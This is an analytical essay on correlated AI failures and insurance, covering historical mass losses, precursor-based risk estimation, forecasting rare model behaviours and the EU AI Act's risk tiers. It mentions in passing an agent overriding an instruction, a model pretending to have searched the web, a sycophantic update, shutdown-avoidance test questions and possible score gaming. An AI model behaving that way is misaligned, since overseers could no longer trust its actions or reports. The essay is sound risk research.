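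| Measure | Every failure separate | Update's failures grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in 200 years | 399,000 | 199,001 |
| Average number of losses a year | 1,995 | 995 |
| Largest loss | $50 | $10 million |
| Average annual loss | $99,750 | $99,750 |
| 99.9% quantile, with Poisson counts | About $107,000 | About $10 million |

Counting the 200,000 failures that share a cause as one loss halves the frequency of losses and makes the largest loss 200,000 times as big. If we count them separately, the Poisson model treats them as independent and spreads them evenly over two centuries, so it misses the dangerous year when they happen together.

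The rule works only if someone knows the cause, which may take years to establish. The size of the recorded loss also depends on who keeps the records. If the faulty update hit ten companies equally, each would group its own failures and record a $1 million event. Nobody would record the $10 million loss unless the companies pooled their data and noted which supplier was responsible.

Insurers face the same choice when they write policies. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point out that a repeated AI error could count as one claim, with one limit and one deductible, or as many separate claims. Suppose a policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit per claim. If the 200,000 failures count as a single claim, the insurer pays $5 million. If each $50 failure is a separate claim, none of them reaches the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. The effect reverses for larger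 losses. Fifty customers who each lose $4 million could cost the insurer only $5 million as a single claim, but $195 million as separate claims, unless the policy also limits the total for the year.

### Three large losses made of small ones

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover a borrower's loan repayments after illness or redundancy. British banks sold as many as 64 million policies, often to people who didn't need them or could never have claimed. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, firms received more than 32 million complaints and paid out £38.3 billion between January 2011 and December 2019. That is an average of about £1,200 per complaint, including those that firms rejected.

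The PPI sales had common causes, including high commissions and similar sales methods. Court decisions then made many old sales expensive at about the same time. In 2011 the High Court rejected the banks' challenge to the regulator's rules on complaints, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that failing to disclose a very large commission could make a sale unfair. A bank looking at its complaints in 2005 would have had little reason to forecast losses on this scale.

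Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used an automated calculation to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and assumed they had earned it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and properly claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to owe money. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

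The government refunded the money and agreed to further settlements, including A$475 million in compensation in 2025. These sums don't measure all of the harm. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Knight Capital, a US stock trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and the change reactivated old code on that server. While handling 212 small customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades, losing an average of about $115 on each. Knight bore the loss itself and needed an emergency investment of about $400 million to survive.

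| Case | Number affected | Average amount | Total | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | More than 32 million complaints | £1,200 per complaint | £38.3 billion | People sold the policies |
| Robodebt | 433,000 people | A$4,100 per person | A$1.763 billion in false debts | A simple automated calculation |
| Knight Capital | One firm, 4 million trades | $115 per trade | More than $460 million | Automated trading software |

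None of these cases involved a modern AI model, and by far the largest needed no automation. They show that one decision or fault can cause many modest losses that add up to an enormous total. We can't use them to estimate how often this will happen with AI, because they are famous disasters rather than a representative sample of shared faults. People probably catch most shared faults early.

The PPI payments also show how annual figures can hide the size of a single loss. Under the current Basel rules, a bank divides a loss from one event among the years in which it reaches the accounts. A bank that paid PPI compensation for nine years would therefore record a run of bad years instead of one much worse year.

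### Do different AI models fail together?

Companies can reduce the risk of a shared fault by using different AI models, but less so if those models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

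| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

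Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option, or a mistake in the answer key, can lead two unrelated models to give the same answer and be marked wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection, finding that estimates of excess agreement between models can virtually disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. This is a good reason not to read Kim and colleagues' percentages as proof that the models share hidden flaws. But an insurer has to pay for simultaneous losses whatever the baseline, so it needs to know how often models fail together, not whether they do so more often than expected.

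Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured that more directly. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested 15 models with public weights on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. Yet in mixed pairs, both models accepted 8.9% of the false claims, only slightly below the 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' written answers also had correlated errors.

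The models in this test had high error rates, so two of them would often have been wrong together by chance. Correlation matters far more when failures are rare. If two models each fail 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in one case out of a million. With a correlation of 0.26, both fail in about one case out of 3,800. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays at 0.26 for failures this rare, but a company that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes should not just multiply the two failure rates.

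Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that a larger group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 leading models. On open-ended maths and coding problems, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. But on multiple-choice tests, there were almost no questions that every model got wrong. When so many models choose from a short list of options, at least one will probably pick the right answer, even by luck. Real tasks such as writing code or deciding what to tell a customer are usually more like the open-ended problems.

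Some evidence suggests that better models make the problem worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. When the models received misleading information, prices were five to seven times as far from their proper level as in markets with only random trading. Real markets have rules, people and competing strategies that could weaken or amplify this effect.

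Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. Even with 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with every employer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the common objections to using one algorithm across a whole field are weaker than critics suppose, and doubt that it makes exclusion from every employer more likely. But their argument is mostly about fairness, and a system that is fair on average can still produce very large losses in a bad year.

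These experiments measure whether models make the same mistake on the same task. A mass loss also requires that many users face that task within a short time and that the mistake costs them money. A second provider still protects a company well against an outage or a bad update, because providers release updates separately, but less well against a trick that works on every model.

### Thousands of claims at once

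Insurers worry that an error at one AI provider could lead to thousands of claims. A widely repeated version of this warning, that the industry could survive one $400 million loss but not 10,000 losses at once, comes from a November 2025 Financial Times interview with Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* attributes the figures of "1,000 or 10,000" correlated claims to Kalinich. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* gives a fuller account, in which the tolerable loss is $400 million or $500 million from an AI agent at one company. A few months before the interview, Kalinich (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* that insurance relies on risks that are uncorrelated and easy to diversify, but he did not mention the figure of 10,000.

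Kalinich's remark is a reasonable description of why correlation is dangerous for insurers, but it isn't an estimate of the risk. In these accounts, it includes neither a probability for the mass failure nor a size for each of the 10,000 losses. At $100,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion, and at $1 million each, $10 billion. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain.

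The same caution applies to the $100 billion catastrophe in the report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout and colleagues suppose that an AI disaster causes about that much direct damage, and warn that it could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes the $100 billion as a scenario, not a forecast. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and would benefit if more businesses bought such cover. Kalinich co-wrote the report, so the Aon remark and the AIUC scenario aren't two independent warnings.

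Other insurance firms have reached similar conclusions, though they too sell products connected with the risk. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re thinks a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. A hurricane, by comparison, damages only the places it reaches. The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen concluded from their research that losses can spread even among companies with different AI providers, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*. Aon repeated its concern about failures at major technology providers in November 2026, as Visavadia (2026) reports in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*.

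Insurers' contracts are better evidence that they take the danger seriously, because they lose business by excluding risks. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but not events that could cause "widespread" losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues found that insurers also keep limits on AI cover low, in the tens of millions of dollars. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) recommends that insurers plan separately for frequent small losses and for rare catastrophes that hit many customers. An exclusion like Chubb's has much the same effect, since the insurer covers independent losses and leaves customers to bear the shared ones.

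### What can limit a shared failure?

Companies use the same AI model in different ways. One may let it issue refunds, while another may use it only to draft emails that an employee checks. A fault in the model may therefore hurt some users badly and hardly affect others. If the faulty update in the example had raised the failure rate for only a tenth of interactions, the 99.9% quantile would have been about $1 million instead of $10 million.

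Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that some cyber insurance specialists consider widespread catastrophic losses from AI unlikely in the near term, partly because many companies still use AI agents in limited or experimental ways. This protection will weaken as companies give agents more authority. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* cites a European Systemic Risk Board study that found single points of failure among the few large AI providers and correlated exposures among companies that use similar models.

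Rolling back the faulty update quickly can help even more. The example assumed that the update stayed in place for a year, but an operator that noticed the fault sooner would lose much less.

| Time until the operator withdraws the update | Failures that year | 99.9% quantile of annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 200,000 | $10 million |
| One month | 17,600 | $880,000 |
| One week | 4,800 | $240,000 |
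| One day | 1,550 | $79,000 |

OpenAI took about a week to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update. If a flaw lasted only that long, the 99.9% quantile in the example would be about 2% of what it would be if the flaw lasted a full year. Trout and colleagues add that AI companies replace or patch much of their technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses than in a slower industry.

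Rollback depends on someone noticing the problem, and quiet failures can last for years. Robodebt operated from 2015 to 2019 even though many people disputed their debts. A quick rollback also helps little if the system does its damage faster. Knight lost $460 million in one morning, and trying to roll back made matters worse. The SEC found that staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old faulty code on those servers too. A rollback also can't recover money that an agent has already sent or data that it has leaked.

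Contracts can limit how much of a shared loss reaches one company. AI suppliers often cap their liability to customers, and Gallagher Re notes that this leaves the companies using AI to bear the losses. The total stays the same, but thousands of companies may together survive a loss that would have bankrupted a single supplier. But a supplier that bears little of the loss has less reason to prevent the fault.

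Suppliers don't always have such caps. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses for others without a limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance did not cover the full cost of an earlier $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors and publishers, which came to about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Those claims also had a common cause, though it was how Anthropic had obtained the books rather than a model's mistakes.

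## Do minor incidents warn of severe ones?

Small incidents, whatever they cost, can be precursors of severe ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle and concluded that they could reduce the major injuries at the top by preventing the less serious accidents at the base.

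### Heinrich's triangle

The evidence for the ratio is weak. Heinrich relied on accident reports filled in by supervisors, and a consultant in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* points out that some of those supervisors had a stake in blaming the worker. Heinrich's files are lost, so nobody can check his figures. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) treats as a myth the belief that reducing the number of accidents brings an equivalent reduction in serious injuries.

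The main objection is that minor and severe accidents often have different causes. Suppose a warehouse has 300 minor injuries a year, 290 from lifting boxes and 10 from forklifts, plus one severe injury from a forklift. Better lifting technique could prevent 97% of the minor injuries without making the severe one less likely. Something similar may have happened across the United States, where the overall workplace injury rate fell substantially in the years before 2014 while the death rate stayed fairly flat.

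Minor accidents can still help predict severe ones. According to the trade magazine ISHN, a US government study found that less severe events at a mine helped predict a later death there. This is compatible with the objection, because a badly run mine probably has more accidents of every kind. An inspector could use minor accidents to decide which mine to visit, but preventing hand injuries there with better gloves wouldn't stop the roof from falling in.

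### Adding up near-accidents at nuclear plants

Since 1979, staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have estimated the probability that each worrying event at a reactor would have led to severe core damage, rather than using a fixed ratio. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million, according to Reyes in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

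US nuclear plants must report any failure of a safety function. Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute" because the NRC has inspectors permanently on site and the penalties are severe (*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004). Analysts then discard most of the reports. They screened out 141 of the 165 from 2024 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

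For each remaining event, the analysts draw an event tree, a diagram of everything that would still have had to go wrong before the core was damaged. They multiply the probabilities along each path. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* gives an example in which a reactor loses its normal feedwater, the water that carries away its heat:

0.95 × 0.26 × 0.12 × 0.32 × 0.28 ≈ 0.003

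The event therefore had about a 0.3% chance of ending in core damage. The simplest estimate of the risk for the whole industry is the sum of the conditional probabilities of all the events, divided by the years of reactor operation.

Suppose a group of plants has three precursors in 100 reactor-years:

| Event | What else would have had to happen | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| The main pump fails | The backup pump is broken | 0.001 |
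| Staff find that the backup pump has been broken for five weeks | The main pump fails during those weeks | 0.001 |
| The plant loses outside power | The emergency generators fail | 0.0001 |

The sum is 0.0021, which gives 0.000021 core damage accidents per reactor-year, or about one in 48,000 reactor-years.

This figure is too high because the first two events lead to the same accident, in which both pumps are out at once. If the main pump really fails once in 100 reactor-years and the backup is broken 0.1% of the time, the two failures coincide 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 times per reactor-year. The first two rows contribute 0.00002 because the method counts the accident once for each pump. The correct total is 0.000011, so adding the probabilities nearly doubles the estimated risk.

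Statisticians have proposed several corrections. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three alternatives, using events from 1990 to 1993. The comparison can't show which method is most accurate because nobody knows the true frequency of core damage.

The original study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered events from 1969 to 1979. Analysts identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports. From the precursors they estimated a rate of 0.0023 severe core damage accidents per reactor-year, or about one every 430 reactor-years. Three Mile Island, in 1979, is the only such accident at a US commercial plant in those years that most people remember, and one accident is too few to test the estimate.

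A simple count of precursors would have been misleading. There were 58 in 1980 and 1981, or 29 a year, compared with about 15 a year before. Yet the estimated frequency of core damage fell by 93%, to 0.00016 per reactor-year, because the events were less serious. Sattison attributes this to more reliable systems, extra safeguards and fewer connected failures. (Sattison also warns against reading later reports as a trend, because the screening rules and risk models kept changing.)

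The weights can differ greatly. Of the 63 precursors in 1985, one had a conditional probability of at least 1%, while 23 had probabilities below one in a million. Together, those 23 contributed less than a thousandth as much to the total as the worst event did.

An AI developer could easily copy the arithmetic but would find it much harder to build the event trees, which require a list of the remaining safeguards and a failure rate for each. The NRC could draw on a detailed 1975 risk study of nuclear plants and on years of equipment records. When an AI agent ignores an instruction, nobody has comparable data on how often the next safeguard would fail, or whether it would fail for the same reason the instruction did.

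### From near collisions to crashes

Road-safety researchers can sometimes avoid event trees because they can measure how close two cars came to colliding. One common measure is the time between the first car leaving a spot and the second car reaching it, where zero means a crash.

The researchers record the small gaps at a junction for hours or weeks and fit an extreme value model, often the generalised Pareto distribution that banks used for large losses. They reverse the scale so that smaller gaps count as more extreme, then extend the curve to a gap of zero. This lets them estimate the crash rate even if no crash has occurred.

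The estimate can be very sensitive to the curve's shape. Suppose a junction has 50 gaps below two seconds each day and the fitted scale β is 0.3 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that one of these encounters is a crash | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 790 | 23 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 59,000 | 0.3 |
| −0.15 | 0 | 0 |

A few hours of video may not be enough to distinguish these curves, even though one implies a crash every couple of weeks and another implies that crashes are impossible.

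Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the approach in 2006 on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. At seven of the 12 junctions, their estimates fell within the range implied by past crash records. They called the relationship promising, but their estimates had large margins of error because they had observed each junction only briefly. Five misses out of 12 is also a lot, since a small number of recorded crashes gives a wide range, which an estimate is more likely to fall within.

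Longer recordings would reduce the random error but might not correct for a difference in causes. In most near collisions, at least one driver sees the danger and brakes. If many crashes happen because neither driver was looking, those crashes don't belong on the same curve as near collisions.

### Do banks' past losses predict later ones?

Banks have much better data on whether past losses predict later ones. *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, by Curti and Migueis, uses 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 large US banks between 2000 and 2017. It predicts each bank's total loss in a quarter from its losses over the previous year, after adjusting for the bank's size, profitability, capital and several other characteristics.

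Curti and Migueis found that the number of past losses provided most of the information about future losses. A 1% increase in frequency was associated with a 0.85% increase in the next quarter's total loss, compared with 0.39% for a 1% increase in average severity. Comparing 1% increases understates the difference, because their frequency measure varies much more than their severity measure. An increase of one standard deviation in the frequency measure roughly triples the predicted loss, while an increase of one standard deviation in the severity measure adds only about 14%.

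Frequency also helped predict bad quarters. Curti and Migueis estimated the 95% quantile, the loss that a bank exceeds in one quarter out of 20. Increasing frequency by one standard deviation again roughly triples this loss, while increasing severity by one standard deviation raises it by about 39%, though that estimate is much less certain. An earlier version of the research, *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (Curti and Migueis, 2016), also found that frequency measures were especially useful for predicting tail losses.

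The result held across all seven types of loss when Curti and Migueis used the number of past losses. When they used the total amount lost, it held for every type except damage to physical assets, which depends more on the weather than on how well a bank is run. Severity on its own predicted higher losses in only the two most expensive types. After severe system failures, banks tended to have lower losses of that type, perhaps because they had invested in repairs.

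Curti and Migueis think past losses are a proxy for things that are hard to measure, such as a bank's controls and its appetite for risk. These change slowly, so a bank that makes many mistakes this year will probably make many next year. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the frequency of past losses kept nearly all its predictive power, but their severity lost it. Frequency also predicted losses better than an index of risk management quality did.

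This is good evidence that frequent losses are a warning, and a reason to doubt the Basel formula's use of the total amount alone. But the study, like McLemore and Mihov's, left out losses as small as System A's. It also provides little evidence about a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, which is far beyond a 95% quantile.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

AI developers can create their own near misses by testing a model before release. But a test might contain only a thousand queries, while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict the worst responses in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing went wrong.

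A model's responses to the same query vary, so a query that gets a refusal once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It measures how close the query came to causing a failure.

The method converts the ten highest query probabilities into scores, using −log(−log p) for each probability p. It then plots each score against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, fits a straight line and extends it. For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the bad response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the bad response 1% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 will do so 10% of the time.

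To test this, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from larger samples. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword because this takes much less work than collecting and checking whole answers. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten into factors.

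| Quantity forecast | Typical error, straight-line method | Typical error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 300 times |

Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, where even a factor of 50 may not matter in practice. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, which Jones and colleagues fitted to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

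They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under thousands of different instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by only about five percentage points on average. But a model's answers to these questions may not resemble what it does when working as an agent.

In all these tests, the small and large samples came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking for different things, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

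#### Did the forecasts hold up?

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecasts could be badly wrong on real user prompts. They used prompts from a public collection of chats marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The straight-line method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

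The researchers identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The scores must continue along the straight line far beyond the test, and the test must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They studied the second condition with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the ordinary prompts carry little information about the attacks, no method of drawing the line can correct a forecast from a test that contained none.

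To reduce the forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model so that its worst scores lay closer to the line. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the real toxic prompts. They warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, although their checks found no sign of this.

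Another weakness of the original method was that it used one fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer to a query. Its method samples from a copy of the model that has deliberately been made less safe, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original.

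Their results also show why one clean test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording a query, even without trying to trick the model, could raise the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

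Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of their reworded queries to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. But they split the queries at random, and the pool had 25 versions of each question, so most questions would have appeared in both parts. This is a much easier test than predicting how a model will respond to new kinds of question.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a severe failure in stages. The researchers generate random prompts, keep those that produce the worst responses and search nearby prompts for worse responses. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, and one in ten of those reaches the next, the probability of reaching both is one in 100. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model would produce extremely long responses.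 However, the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical formula, and the researchers say the results do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

#### A comparison with real deployments

OpenAI has compared forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next response. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the simulated responses, and again in real conversations once the new model was in use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

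Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

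For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better for the behaviours that changed most, which are the ones a developer would most want to know about.

This method measures common failures directly and does not extrapolate to severe ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one example would be about 10%.

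### When can we extrapolate?

Minor incidents can help estimate how often severe ones occur only if both share part of the same causal path. A broken backup pump at a nuclear plant is useful evidence because engineers can trace how its failure could lead to damage to the reactor core. Back sprains from lifting boxes don't help estimate the rate of forklift deaths because the two happen in different ways.

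Small incidents may help predict who is at greater risk of severe ones, even when the two have different immediate causes. For example, a bank's small and large losses can both result from the same poor controls. A supervisor can then use the small losses to decide which banks to worry about, but not to estimate the size or probability of the largest loss.

Two AI incidents may not share a mechanism, even if they involve the same model. The chatbot's invented refund policy was a factual error, whereas the Replit agent overrode an instruction, so we can learn little from the chatbot's error about how often agents override instructions.

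Pooling different kinds of incidents can make a system look far safer than the evidence justifies. If 3,000 independent incidents could each have become severe and none did, we can be 95% confident that the chance of one becoming severe is below about 0.1%. But if only 30 of them involved an agent overriding an instruction, we have just those 30 to judge that kind of failure by, and can be 95% confident only that the chance of one becoming severe is below about 10%.

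## Do tiered AI rules give frequent minor failures too little weight?

Tiered rules give frequent minor failures too little weight if the duties attached to a system depend on its purpose and not on the total harm it causes. The main test case is the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, whereas regulators elsewhere had mostly relied on ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but it assigns most duties by a system's intended purpose and whether that purpose is on a list.

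Even the definition of risk doesn't clearly account for the number of harms. Suppose one system causes an average of five independent harms a year, and another causes 100,000 of the same size. The probability of at least one harm in a year is 99.3% for the first system and practically 100% for the second. If the definition refers to that probability, the two systems have nearly the same risk, although the second does 20,000 times as much harm. An assessor can avoid this problem by also considering how many people a system affects, as some parts of the Act require.

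### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is its first annual review of the banned and high-risk uses. It lists four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk.

The Act bans practices in the first category. They include manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

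A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but must document the reasons.

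The transparency rules cover chatbots, which must make clear that they are machines, and AI-generated content such as deepfakes. Almost everything else has minimal risk and no specific duties.

Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must supply documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

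Several of these rules can apply at once. The provider of a chatbot that screens job applicants will have to meet the high-risk rules for recruitment and tell applicants they are talking to a machine. The developer of the underlying model has its own duties.

### Which duties apply in December 2026?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and took effect on 27 July 2026. Its stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

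| Rules | What brings a system or model under them | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | A listed practice | Since 2 February 2025, with two more since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | General capabilities, with extra duties for systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency | Dealing with people directly, or generating content | Since 2 August 2026; until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
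| High-risk, Annex III | A listed use in one of eight areas | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | A regulated product, or a part that keeps it safe | From 2 August 2028 |

The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems formally began on 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so in practice no provider has to file these reports. For now, only developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to report incidents under the Act.

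Many older systems may never come under the high-risk rules. A provider that sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore run an old hiring tool for years, with its usual rate of minor errors, and never have to report anything under the Act.

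The European Union also narrowed the Annex I route. A component used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This follows the logic of the Act, but it excludes components whose failures are merely annoying, however often they fail.

### Light duties for systems with millions of users

The criticism is easiest to understand by comparing a popular system with light duties to a less common one with heavy duties. The figures here are invented.

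| | Customer-service chatbot | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 500 million | 20,000 |
| Share of uses that go wrong | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cost of each failure | €20 | €5,000 |
| Average annual loss | €10 million | €1 million |
| Category | Transparency | High-risk |

The chatbot does ten times as much damage as the CV tool, but its provider only has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The CV tool's provider needs a risk management system, logs, human oversight and a monitoring plan.

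Some of this difference is justified. Being wrongly rejected for a job may harm an applicant in more than financial ways, and if we value each wrongful rejection at €50,000, the two systems do equal harm. And if the chatbot's failures are independent, preventing them would barely reduce the risk of a disaster.

The light duties are harder to defend if the failures share a cause. If a faulty update raised the chatbot's error rate, the transparency rules would not require the provider to look for the fault or report it.

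Self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support without claiming to treat an illness, are an example. The European Commission found that most don't fit any use listed in Annex III. The most harmful ones may fall under the prohibitions, and those that detect emotions are high-risk, but the rest mainly have to disclose that they are AI. The Commission decided to monitor them and collect more evidence.

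EU rules on data protection, unfair commercial practices and online platforms also apply, whatever category an AI system is in. The AI Act lets national authorities investigate any AI system they have reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But an authority has to learn of the problem first, and a customer who loses €20 may not complain.

### Which failures must a provider report?

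Providers of high-risk systems will have to report only "serious incidents". The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

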